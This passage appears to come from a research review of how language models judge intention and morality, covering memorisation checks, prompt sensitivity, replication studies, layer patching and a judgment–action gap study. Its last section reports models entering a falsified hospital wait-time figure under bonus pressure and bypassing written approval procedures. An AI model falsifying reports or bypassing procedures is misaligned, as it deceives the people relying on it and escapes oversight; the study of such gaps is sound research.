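| Reverse the meaning but keep most of the words | The answer stays the same | The model may be reading carelessly |
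| Ask the model to name the study or complete its text | It succeeds | Knowing a study doesn't prove that the knowledge affected the answer, and failing doesn't prove that the study was absent from training |
| Name the study in the prompt | The effect appears only then | The name may work as an instruction |
| Measure how predictable the text is to the model | The wording becomes predictable after a few words | The check covers only the exact wording |
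| Search the training text | The study is there | Most companies don't release this text |

A new version of the chairman story with the same structure could have a ferry operator change the timetable to save fuel, knowing that the waves will destroy (or build up) a sandbank where birds nest. A reversed version could keep the word "harm" but have the program harm the illegal ivory trade. If a model still answered "intentional" in every run, it might be responding to the word or to the familiar story. People would have to answer the new versions too, since nobody knows in advance how large the human effect would be.

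*R.U.Psycho?* (2025) shows why models' answers need to be compared with human answers to the same story. It retold the trolley problem as an airplane crash. GPT-4o chose to divert the trolley 100% of the time but the airplane only 75.2% of the time, which could mean it had memorised the trolley version. But Aya-23, another model from 2024, went from 30.4% for the trolley to 100% for the airplane. Without human answers to the airplane story, we can't tell which of these changes departs from human judgment.

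The predictability check relies on the probabilities that a model assigns to each word. *Centaur* (2024) added up the logarithms of these probabilities from the start of a prompt and fitted the curve

$$f(x) = -A(1 - e^{-Bx}),$$

where $x$ is the position in the text. If a model has memorised a passage, the first few words are enough to make the rest almost certain, so the curve soon flattens and $B$ is large. The check found no sign of memorised prompts in Centaur's experiments. But a model could know that people call the chairman's harm intentional without having memorised the story word for word.

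Another option is to use studies published after the model's training data ends. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends this but warns that outsiders can't verify the cutoff dates companies report.

### Naming the experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) combined two of these checks on well-known experiments, none of which was a moral vignette. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the content was either the textbook version or an invented equivalent. One experiment was Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which a person judges the length of lines after several others have all given the same wrong answer. Another tested framing, here the tendency to choose a sure option more often when outcomes are described as gains than as losses. A third tested the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a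 failing project because of what has already been invested in it.

The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Conformity is the percentage of all answers that followed the group in trials where the group was wrong, and the other two effects are differences in percentage points.

| Effect | People | Textbook, not named | Textbook, named | Invented, not named | Invented, named |
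|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 37 | 0 | 83 | 0 | 39 |
| Framing | 50 | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 |
| Sunk cost | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the model conformed, it sometimes stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer, which looks more like playing the part of a participant than misjudging the lines. The framing effect was stronger with invented content, so the model was not simply recalling the textbook percentages. But it may have learned from published research that framing experiments generally produce a difference between gains and losses, in which case a new story would not remove that influence.

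Naming the conformity experiment in the prompt could also have acted as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests testing this with a false label, such as calling the experiment a study of anchoring, but has not yet done so. Most of the evidence also comes from one model, and the textbook and invented versions of the framing task used only one scenario each. Naming the conformity experiment had almost no effect on two Llama models unless the prompt also described the model as agreeable.

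These results show that a model doesn't necessarily reproduce a famous finding, even if it was probably in the training text. The conformity and sunk cost experiments are among the best known in psychology, yet gpt-oss-120B showed neither effect when the prompt didn't name them. The same could be true of the side-effect effect. Running the chairman story and a new equivalent, each with and without Knobe's name, would help test this.

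### Settings that change the answer

Changing the order of the options reversed an older model's praise for the chairman, but order doesn't necessarily distort the overall pattern of a model's judgments. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked models to choose which of two patients should receive a transplant. Swapping the patients' positions changed some individual choices but had no clear effect on which attributes the models favoured. An average over many stories may therefore be more trustworthy than the verdict on any one of them, if the experimenter uses both orders.

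Raising the temperature often fails to produce varied answers. For a few of their stories, Nie and colleagues drew ten answers from each chat model at a high temperature, and each model gave the same answer to a given story all ten times. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) repeated experiments from the Many Labs project at several temperatures. It could not calculate an effect size for some of them because the answers varied too little, a problem called the "correct answer" effect.

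Emotional framing can have a large effect. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, either by describing a feeling in the prompt or by altering the model's internal activity. A prompt describing mild fear stopped it from gambling. Disgust made its moral condemnation harsher under both methods, while its ratings of harm and wrongness remained positively related. Anger made it punish more severely. The effects were less stable in moral and legal vignettes than in choices about money, possibly in part because the researchers had rewritten the vignettes to avoid testing memory.

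In comparisons of harm with help, the story about harm is often more upsetting, so its tone could make a model's judgments harsher regardless of what the person in the story did. An experimenter could test for this by adding an upsetting but irrelevant event to both versions.

The effect of an assigned persona seems to depend on what the persona describes. In Wu and Dreher's study, personas that specified age, gender or student status barely changed the motives that models attributed to Dr Bauer. Bose's personas described a disposition, and one sentence about being "comfortable disagreeing with others" reversed the framing effect, from 62 points to −32. In another of Bose's experiments, the model was asked to do a burdensome favour. It always agreed when given an agreeable persona and almost never when given a disagreeable one, whether or not the other party had first done it a favour. A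 persona that describes the behaviour under study can hide the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

Nie and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 models 25 personas, and agreement with people on the moral stories ranged from 18.5% to 37.1%. Some of that range is probably chance. The best persona was "a really cool guy", which has no obvious connection to judging more like other people, and the same model scored 32.3% without a persona.

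They also used a program to search for the prompt that produced the most human-like answers. For the moral stories, it found "James is a consequentialist" (someone who judges acts by their results), which raised agreement to 40.4%. But the model became worse at rating acts that most people permitted as more permissible than acts that most people did not. The probability that it would do so fell from 0.67 to 0.46, slightly below chance. The prompt probably improved the match on stories that divided people but made the model worse at telling the clear cases apart.

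Reasoning before answering can remove or strengthen a human-like pattern. In Huang's study, it greatly reduced the influence of yes-or-no wording on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tak and colleagues found that with reasoning on, Qwen3 mostly chose the option with the higher expected value and showed little loss aversion. However, reasoning also made models more responsive to induced emotions. Results from a model that answers immediately therefore may not apply to the same model when it reasons.

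### What happened in 156 experiments

In a much larger study, *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 vignette experiments from psychology and management journals with three models that are now out of date. These experiments are less famous than the chairman story. *Nature Computational Science* has since published the study, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*.

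Cui and colleagues distinguished main effects from interactions. A main effect is the average difference made by one change to the story, such as changing harm to help in the chairman study. In an interaction, the effect of one change depends on another. An example is the finding that bad acts count for more in judgments of honesty, but good performances count for more in judgments of intelligence.

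| Result | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects reproduced | 72.7% | 80.6% | 76.2% |
| Interactions reproduced | 45.7% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| Significant main effect where people showed none | 67.8% | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| Average effect size (about 0.27 in people) | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

The effect sizes are correlations on Fisher's z scale, to make them easier to compare. An effect counted as reproduced if it was significant and in the same direction as in people.

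*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) found an even larger gap, reproducing 76% of 111 main effects in media research but only 27% of 22 interactions. Interactions are also harder to replicate in people, partly because detecting them takes larger samples, so the gap isn't necessarily a weakness of the models. Still, a model's success with a simple contrast between harm and help is a poor guide to whether it will reproduce interactions.

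The third row of the table is more worrying. GPT-4 produced a significant result for 80.6% of all main effects, and people did for 73.4%. Together with the 67.8% in the table, these figures imply that GPT-4 found a significant effect in about 85% of the cases where people had shown one. GPT-4 was therefore only about 1.25 times as likely to produce a significant result when people showed the effect as when they didn't. Some human studies may have missed real effects because their samples were too small, but probably not enough to make a significant result from a model a reliable sign of a human effect.

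The models' larger effects come partly from low variation in their answers and partly from a stronger response to the changes in the stories. GPT-4's answers had a standard deviation 45% smaller than people's, and its average difference between conditions was 147% larger. In about a third of the studies, Cui and colleagues had adapted the prompts, for example to emphasise details that GPT-4 had ignored. These changes could have inflated the results, although the adapted studies did not replicate more often than the others.

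Replication rates also varied by topic. GPT-4 reproduced 41.5% of main effects in studies involving race, compared with 76.8% in other studies. The abstract also lists ethics among the topics with significantly lower replication rates, but the main text reports no significant drop for ethics in GPT-4 or Claude.

Cui and colleagues looked for signs of memory by comparing studies that were more or less likely to be in the models' training data. GPT-4 reproduced 75.0% of main effects published before 2022 and 68.2% of later ones. It reproduced 73.5% of those from open-access articles and 65.1% of those from paywalled ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, but judging by the published p-values, only gaps of at least about 9 and 14 points would have been. The comparison by date is less informative for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, which came out in 2024 and could have been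 trained on the later articles too.

In preliminary tests, GPT-4 could not give accurate information about the articles in the sample, so the models' success with these experiments is some evidence that they can reproduce main effects without remembering the study. It doesn't show that they do so with the chairman story, which is far better known.

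## Do the asymmetries come from pretraining or from post-training?

The asymmetries mostly appear in models' answers after post-training, but pretraining may still supply the judgments behind them. In two studies from 2025, base models showed little or none of the side-effect effect, omission bias or no-bias, while their post-trained versions showed them clearly. But base models are not good at answering questionnaires, and a model that answered almost at random would show no asymmetry either.

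### The side-effect effect before and after post-training

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bianca Raimondi, Daniela Dalbagno and Maurizio Gabbrielli looked for the side-effect effect in base and post-trained versions of several small models from 2023 and 2024. They used 80 short scenarios from an earlier study of people, 40 with a harmful side effect and 40 with a helpful one. In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows that it will kill babies and doesn't care. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill intentionally caused the deaths.

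Each version of each model rated every scenario 283 times, to match the number of people in the earlier study. The temperature varied at random between 0.85 and 1.15. The researchers averaged the ratings for each kind of side effect and defined the effect as

$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{help}}.$$

| Respondent | Base: harm | Base: help | Base: effect | Post-trained: harm | Post-trained: help | Post-trained: effect |
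|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

People's ratings averaged 7.62 for harm and 4.47 for help, a difference of 3.15. This is a rough benchmark because it comes from a separate study in which 22 people rated only 20 of the 80 scenarios.

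The effect grew in all six models. That consistency is better evidence than the paper's tiny p-values, which come from repeated runs. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, the effect reached about half the size seen in people. Both models rated harm as slightly more intentional than people did, but they also rated help as about two points more intentional.

Post-training raised the ratings for help in every model except Gemma 2 27B. In Mistral, the average rating rose by 4.45 points for harm and 2.84 for help, so nearly two-thirds of the increase for harm did not depend on the side effect being bad. Much of the effect of post-training was to make the models more likely to call any foreseen side effect intentional, or perhaps just to give high numbers. By contrast, the three models from 2023 that always called the harm in the chairman story intentional never called the help intentional.

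Raimondi and colleagues also conclude that the effect increases with model size. It did in the post-trained Gemma models, rising from 3.08 to 3.83 to 6.07, nearly twice the human effect. But it was no larger in the 8B Llama model than in the 1B one.

### Swapping activations between the two versions

Raimondi and colleagues used layer patching to find where in the model the effect arises. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a set of numbers, its activations, to the next. A base model and its post-trained version have the same architecture, so an experimenter can run both on one story, replace the post-trained model's activations at one layer with the base model's, and let the post-trained model finish from there. The researchers did this separately for each layer and recalculated the effect each time.

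Activations differed between harm stories and help stories mainly in the middle and later layers of the post-trained models, and differed little in any layer of the base models. Patching the most influential layer reduced the effect from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. The paper concludes that post-training stores the bias in a small set of middle-to-late layers, and that patching can remove it without retraining the model.

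This is less specific than it sounds. A layer's activations carry the results of everything the earlier layers computed. Replacing them for a story $x$ at layer $l$ therefore produces a hybrid,

$$\text{answer} = F^{\text{post}}_{l+1 \to L}\big(F^{\text{base}}_{1 \to l}(x)\big),$$

where $F$ stands for a block of layers and $L$ is the number of layers. The hybrid consists of the lower part of the base model and the upper part of the post-trained one. If the patch is at the last layer, almost nothing of the post-trained model is left, so the hybrid has to answer much as the base model does. Since the base model has hardly any side-effect effect, some late patch was almost bound to remove it. The same patch would remove nearly anything else that post-training had taught the model, such as politeness.

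The size of the reduction is also odd. If patching only undid post-training, the effect should fall to the base model's level, which was 0.24, 0.06 and 0.51 in these three models, but it fell further in all of them. Selection may explain some of this, because the paper reports the layer with the smallest remaining effect, and the smallest of several dozen noisy values tends to be too small. Joining parts of two models may also disrupt the answers. A hybrid that rated every story 5 would have an effect of zero without having lost a moral bias in any interesting sense. The paper gives only the difference between the two averages after patching. The averages themselves would help to rule out this kind of disruption, as would scores on unrelated tests. If those scores also fell to the base model's level, the patch would have undone much more than a bias.

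The paper suggests that the effect is in the later layers because training generally changes those layers most. If that is right, any habit acquired in post-training would probably be there too, so we can learn little about moral judgment from the effect's location.

### Omission bias and the no-bias

Cheung and colleagues made a similar comparison for the biases they had found in moral advice. According to Dolan, their fourth experiment tested three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version trained as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was trained on people's responses in psychology experiments. The chatbot showed strong omission bias and a strong bias toward answering "no", but the base model and Centaur did not.

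The base model's result alone would be weak evidence, because a model that answers "yes" and "no" at random favours inaction half the time under either wording and so shows neither bias. Centaur is more informative because it has learned to answer experimenters' questions. It also received further training without acquiring the biases, which suggests that something specific to chatbot training causes them. However, Centaur learned from people, who have hardly any no-bias, so its training could have removed a tendency that the base model's erratic answers had hidden.

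Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that efforts to align the model for chatbot use "induced the biases". The abstract of the earlier version, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, says more cautiously that they "likely arise" from fine-tuning. The caution seems right because the comparison covers only one model family. Comparing finished models also can't separate the effects of the different parts of chatbot training, which include example answers to imitate, people's ratings of answers and safety training.

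Human ratings are a plausible cause. One person may find it sensible when a model advises against leaving an important call, and another may find it equally sensible when the model advises against staying. Neither sees the other answer, so neither can penalise the contradiction. Maier makes the related point that collecting people's evaluations of responses isn't enough to detect such biases, and that developers should test for inconsistency directly.

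Post-training doesn't always produce a no-bias, however, since some of the commercial assistants in Huang's study had almost none. Huang also found that a model can judge a dilemma consistently even when its yes-or-no answers change with the wording of the question. When the models rated how acceptable each action was, using 24 differently worded scales, the spread across wordings was typically 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, far below the shift of 0.91 that yes-or-no wording caused in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models also wrote decisions in their own words, and when another model classified these, they agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87).

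So post-training could give a model a habit of answering "no" without changing its view of the dilemma. Similar habits also occur outside moral questions. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Llama 3.1 chose the option labelled B in about 77% of cases in a set-comparison task.

The two 2025 studies differ on whether post-training makes a model more like people. In one, it brought models closer to human ratings of side effects, except for Gemma 2 27B, which overshot. In the other, it gave Llama 3.1 a no-bias that people hardly have. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study in which post-training also made models less like people. Its researchers recommend base models or models like Centaur for simulating human behaviour. On present evidence, the answer depends on which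 judgment is tested.

### Can a base model answer the question?

The base models' ratings of side effects look a lot like random guesses. A program that picked whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would average 5 for both kinds of story, and its average over 40 stories would have a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs. The three base models in the main comparison had averages between 3.55 and 5.59, with standard deviations of about 0.6. Gemma 2 9B's difference of 0.51 is too large to be chance variation between runs, so the ratings weren't all random, but most of them may have been.

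Guessing shrinks an effect in proportion. If a share $g$ of the answers has nothing to do with the story, then

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (1-g)\,\Delta_{\text{real}}.$$

Suppose the base version of Llama 3.1 8B makes the same judgments as the post-trained version but gives a random number 85% of the time. Its effect would be 15% of the post-trained version's 1.60, or 0.24, which matches the observed effect. Its averages would be 5.47 for harm and 5.23 for help, compared with the observed 5.59 and 5.35. For the same explanation to hold, 87% of the answers would have to be random for Gemma 2 9B and 96% for Mistral. The close fit for Llama doesn't prove this explanation, but the base models' small effects are compatible with a full-sized asymmetry obscured by random answers.

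A few control questions would show whether the base model can rate intentionality at all. An experimenter could ask whether Bill intentionally released the gadget, which should get a rating near 10, and whether someone who tripped intentionally broke a vase, which should get one near 0. If the base model can't separate these two cases, its ratings of side effects mean very little. If it separates them by eight points and still shows no side-effect effect, the base model really does lack the effect. Raimondi and colleagues report no such control.

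Another option is to replace rating scales with the probabilities a model assigns to the next word. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tested seven base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and their seven post-trained versions this way. Each model was given pairs of unfinished sentences that differed in a word or two, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground is". A model's preference was the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus that of 14 negative ones.

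How readily a model gives a verdict depends strongly on the prompt. In early tests with Llama 3.2 1B, evaluative words received between 2% and 16% of the probability when the sentence stood alone without the word "morally". Adding two example sentences before it, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tire bad, raised this to between 31% and 63%. Across all 14 models, the words that counted as answers received 2% to 3% of the probability after the bare sentence, but the models still favoured the positive words for the better conduct in 94% to 97% of the pairs. An experimenter who sampled one word at a time from a base model would mostly get words that express no verdict, and could easily conclude that the model has no moral preferences.

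### Moral judgment, evaluation in general, or the word "morally"

Unlike a story about help, a story about harm involves wrongdoing, contains words like "kill", describes something unpleasant, and calls for a negative evaluation, moral or otherwise. A component of the model that behaves differently on the two stories could be responding to any of these differences. Liga and colleagues designed their pairs to test whether a component responds to moral content, to any judgment of conduct against a norm, or to the word "morally" in the prompt.

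Their moral pairs differ in matters like harm, honesty or fairness. Other pairs have the same form but involve prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, such as inspecting the tent before a camping trip or forgetting it. A third group describes better and worse things or situations without judging anyone's conduct. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which enough raters agreed. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how moral the difference was, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2. Every pair appeared both with and without the word "morally".

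The researchers then looked at attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier words. They ran a model on the worse phrase, copied in one head's output from the better phrase, and measured how much the verdict changed. At first this made nearly everything look moral. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on neutral ones, simply because almost every head's effects were larger on the moral pairs. To correct for this, they divided each head's effect $e_{ih}$ on a pair $i$ by the sum for all heads:

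$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}.$$

They picked the ten heads in each model that had seemed most tied to moral judgment and tested them on the new pairs. These heads accounted for about the same share of the effect on moral pairs, such as one about mocking a child, as on pairs about other norms, such as one about forgetting the tent. The ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96).

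The ten heads aren't limited to conduct. Without the word "morally", they had the same share on phrases about someone winning or losing a raffle as on phrases about norms. But they do contribute to moral verdicts. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a published set of acceptable and unacceptable acts, removing their output reduced the difference between the two kinds of act by a median of 37% to 39%. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

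Liga and colleagues used a second method, sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into a small number of recurring patterns called features. The features that had seemed to track morality mostly responded to the word "morally". They were almost as active when "is morally" followed a phrase about a harvest after steady rain as when it followed a moral phrase. They were nearly inactive for a moral phrase without the word.

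The models have some information specific to morality. When asked which standard a phrase fell under, they gave the same answer as the human raters for 81% to 92% of the prompts. In seven of the eight models tested this way, removing the activation direction associated with moral words weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11%, and weakened the preference on other pairs less or not at all. But most of the moral verdict seems to come from parts of the model that also produce other verdicts.

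Nobody seems to have applied these controls to the side-effect effect. The patching experiment would need stories with the same good and bad outcomes but no agent, such as one in which a storm kills or saves people. It would also need other questions about the same stories, answered on the same 0-to-10 scale. The researchers would have to choose the layer using half of the stories and measure the effect on the other half. If a patch removed the difference in intention ratings but left the other answers unchanged, they could fairly conclude that it had removed something about moral judgment.

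### What pretraining already supplies

The study by Liga and colleagues also provides direct evidence about where moral judgment comes from, because it includes both the base and post-trained versions of each model. In their first set of moral pairs, the way the effect was divided among the heads correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 between the two versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, eight of the ten selected heads were the same in both. That model's side-effect effect rose from 0.24 to 1.60 with post-training, even though its mechanism for evaluating conduct changed rather little.

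There are two reasons for caution. The post-trained models received plain text instead of the chat format they were trained on, which may have made them behave more like base models than they normally do. And none of the prompts asked about intention.

Yu, Yi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), using other methods and models of up to 70 billion parameters. They looked for directions in the activations that correspond to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five concerns of moral foundations theory. They then checked whether these directions separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same concerns. They report that this structure emerges in pretraining and that post-training alters only some of it. Strengthening a direction also changed the models' moral answers in predictable ways, so the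 structure plays a causal role in those answers.

Base models therefore seem to distinguish good conduct from bad. The side-effect effect also requires the model's evaluation of the outcome to influence its answer about intention. A base model could have learned that link from human writing, or the model could acquire it in post-training from human raters who have the same asymmetry.

An experimenter could separate these possibilities by briefly training a base model on a rating task with no moral content, such as scoring film reviews from 0 to 10, and then asking it about Bill. If the side-effect effect appeared, it must have come from pretraining, because the film reviews only taught the model to use the scale. If the model passed the control questions about the released gadget and the broken vase but rated harm and help alike, the effect would have to come from some other part of post-training.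 Centaur can already answer such questions, but it is a less suitable subject because the human answers it was trained on could have taught it the asymmetry.

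## Does a model's judgment of others predict what it does itself?

A model's judgment of others only partly predicts what it does itself. Some small open models choose options that they judge wrong for somebody else in the same situation, but the most careful study detected no such gap in others. Researchers have mostly tested larger models by asking what they would do, which is weaker evidence of what they actually do.

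In the chairman story, a model makes a third-person judgment about what somebody else did or should do. A model that works as an assistant or agent also makes its own choices. If it chooses an option that it judged wrong as an observer, it has a judgment–action gap.

### The same choice as observer and as agent

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the gap between judgment and choice in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the research institute Ai2. Each of 248 scenarios sets a moral norm against a reason to break it, such as a bonus for a false report or the time saved by a prohibited shortcut. In one version, the model reads about a person and is asked which option that person should choose. The other version addresses the model as that person and asks it to choose. The two questions are asked in separate calls, so the model's verdict is not in its context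 when it chooses.

In one scenario, Dana reports a hospital's average emergency-room waiting time to the state. The average is 38 minutes, and the state pays a bonus if it is below 30. The bonus funds three jobs, including Dana's, and nobody outside the office has seen the raw logs. Staff filled in two weeks of the data by hand. Dana can enter 38 with a note about those entries, adjust them and enter 29, or ask for an extension. The model consistently judged as an observer that Dana should enter 38, but it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs when it was put in Dana's position.

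Every scenario also has a twin with the same options but no pressure. The twin of Dana's scenario leaves out the bonus and the jobs, and the state can request the log files at any time. In most runs, the model no longer chose the false figure. The twins are needed because changing "Dana" to "you" could by itself change a model's answer.

Reblitz-Richardson counted a gap when the model had a stable verdict against the violation but chose it in most runs. This happened in 19% of the scenarios that passed a screen, compared with 10% of their twins. When a system prompt ordered the model to commit the violation, the figure was 58%. The screen removed scenarios in which the model hardly ever broke the norm or had no stable verdict, so the 19% doesn't apply to all 248 scenarios. The difference of about 10 points between scenarios and twins is uncertain, because its confidence interval reaches down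 to zero.

The probabilities that the model gave to each option are a more precise measure. These are the averages for the violating option in the screened scenarios:

| | As agent | As observer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pressure | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Without pressure | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The part of the gap that Reblitz-Richardson attributes to the pressure is

$$E = (p_{\text{agent}} - p_{\text{observer}})_{\text{pressure}} - (p_{\text{agent}} - p_{\text{observer}})_{\text{no pressure}},$$

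which comes to 0.054 before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.086). Two-thirds of the gap was therefore there with nothing at stake.

### A reasoned verdict against an immediate action

As the observer, the model had to explain its choice, so it reasoned before answering, whereas as the agent it had to reply with a single letter. The gap could therefore mean that the model holds Dana to a stricter standard than itself, or only that it answers differently when it reasons first.

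Reblitz-Richardson argues that the twins control for this difference, since they have it too. But subtracting the twins' gap removes it only if reasoning lowers the probability of a violation by the same number of points with and without pressure. If reasoning lowers the probability by a constant *fraction*, the drop is larger when the probability starts higher. The averages fit a constant fraction well, since the observer's probability was 59% of the agent's with pressure and 57% without. A 42% reduction in both cases would give an $E$ of 0.16 × 0.42, or about 0.07, even in a model that treated itself and Dana the same.

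Another experiment in the study supports this explanation. The model, acting as the agent, either reasoned about what was at stake or restated the situation, under the same length limit. With pressure, OLMo-3's probability of a violation after reasoning was 72% of its probability after restating, and without pressure it was 73%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 30% and 32%.

In a fairer comparison, the model answers with a single letter in both roles. On the same scenarios, this format reduced OLMo-3's gap under pressure from 0.18 to 0.084, and $E$ from 0.054 to 0.030 (0.006 to 0.053). Differences in reasoning probably account for more than half of the original gap, but they can't explain the small remainder.

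### Which models have the gap

Reblitz-Richardson used the single-letter method to compare five models on 586 scenarios, which were not selected by how any model had acted. The table gives $E$ in percentage points. The last column shows how much each model's behaviour changed when it was ordered to commit the violation, as a check that the test could detect a change.

| Model | Extra gap under pressure | 95% interval | Effect of an order |
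|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.8 | 0.8 to 2.9 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.6 | 61.5 |
| Tulu 3 (8B) | 0.1 | −0.7 to 1.0 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.8 | −2.3 to 0.9 | 51.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | −0.1 | −1.1 to 0.8 | 50.1 |

The study could have missed a gap of up to about 1 point in Tulu 3 and GPT-OSS-20B and about 2 points in Qwen2.5. The averages are small partly because many of the scenarios put little pressure on a given model.

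The gaps are larger on scenarios selected for each model's violations, but this selection guarantees some of the increase. Reblitz-Richardson estimated that part by applying the same selection to the twins, then subtracted it. The remaining gap was 7.3 points for OLMo-3, 14.3 for Llama, and about zero for Tulu 3 and GPT-OSS-20B. For Qwen2.5 it was 8.3 points, with an interval from −2.8 to 19.5, so Qwen2.5 may well have a gap on these scenarios.

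Ai2 built Tulu 3 on the same Llama 3.1 base model that Meta used for its own assistant. The gap was 2.7 points larger in Meta's version (1.7 to 3.7). Post-training therefore affects whether a model acts on its verdicts, just as it affects the verdicts. Tulu 3 had no detectable gap even after the first stage of post-training, in which it learned from example answers. But the two developers' methods differ in many ways, and OLMo-3, which does have the gap, also comes from Ai2.

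The result for GPT-OSS-20B is the least secure. The model normally reasons before answering, but it couldn't do so here. Its forced answers matched its freely sampled ones in 69% of cases in one check and 77% in another, below the planned minimum of 80%. It passed only a lower threshold that Reblitz-Richardson set afterwards.

### Reasoning toward the rule

When the agent reasoned about the stakes instead of restating the situation, Llama's probability of a violation fell by 35 percentage points and OLMo-3's by 7.7. These figures aren't comparable because Llama finished its reasoning in 90% of runs and OLMo-3 in only 8%. Adding one sentence that named the norm, without any reasoning, lowered OLMo-3's probability of a violation by about a third as much as reasoning did.

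In most of these scenarios, the option that follows the norm is also the less harmful one. To separate the two, Reblitz-Richardson added 264 scenarios in which following a written approval procedure allows a loss to someone who isn't present. Openly bypassing the procedure prevents the loss and gains the agent nothing. The agent can also contact the approver, which follows the procedure but happens too late to prevent the loss.

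Reasoning made all three models tested less likely to bypass the procedure to protect the absent person. The probability fell by 7.6 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 5.0 in Llama. GPT-OSS-20B bypassed the procedure in 54% of scenarios when it answered immediately and in 25% after reasoning. OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B shifted mainly toward following the procedure, and Llama toward contacting the approver. So reasoning can bring a model's conduct closer to a stated rule without making it less harmful.

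For GPT-OSS-20B, the study also collected verdicts that the model gave after the same level of reasoning. In 25 of 31 clear cases, these verdicts favored the action the model took after reasoning over the one it took immediately. This is a small sample from one model, but it suggests that a reasoned verdict predicts what a model does after reasoning better than what it does without reasoning.

### Do models condemn their own inferences?

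A model could also have a double standard about reasoning. In 2019, Jack Cao, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Mahzarin Banaji found that people use the share of men and women in a profession to estimate who holds a job, but condemn others who do the same. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) repeated the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced.

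In the main experiment, the model read about a man and a woman who work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. It estimated the probability that the man was the pilot, then updated its estimate after learning that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control. Later in the same conversation, it read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. It rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. People's median ratings were between 3 and 4, while GPT-4o's were all 2 and Claude's were all 1. Claude rated fairness and justness at 1 in all 840 of its runs.

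Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models share the human hypocrisy and exaggerate it. But the models may not have made the inference that they condemned. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{doctor} \mid \text{surgery}) = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)n},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the person is a doctor before anyone mentions surgery, $d$ is the share of doctors who perform surgery and $n$ is the share of nurses who do. If $n$ is zero, the answer is 1 whatever $p$ is. The man and the woman are then equally certain to be doctors, and Person X is wrong.

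In a separate experiment, Claude set $n$ to zero in every run and GPT-4o in 99.3% of runs. When a pilot study asked directly about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, both models answered "equally likely" in all 210 runs. Their low accuracy ratings are therefore consistent with their own estimates. Person X would be right if some nurses performed surgery. For example, if $p$ were 70% for the man and 30% for the woman, $d$ were 50% and $n$ were 5%, the probability of being a doctor would be 96% for the man and 81% for the woman. The same objection applies to the 35% of people who also set $n$ to zero.

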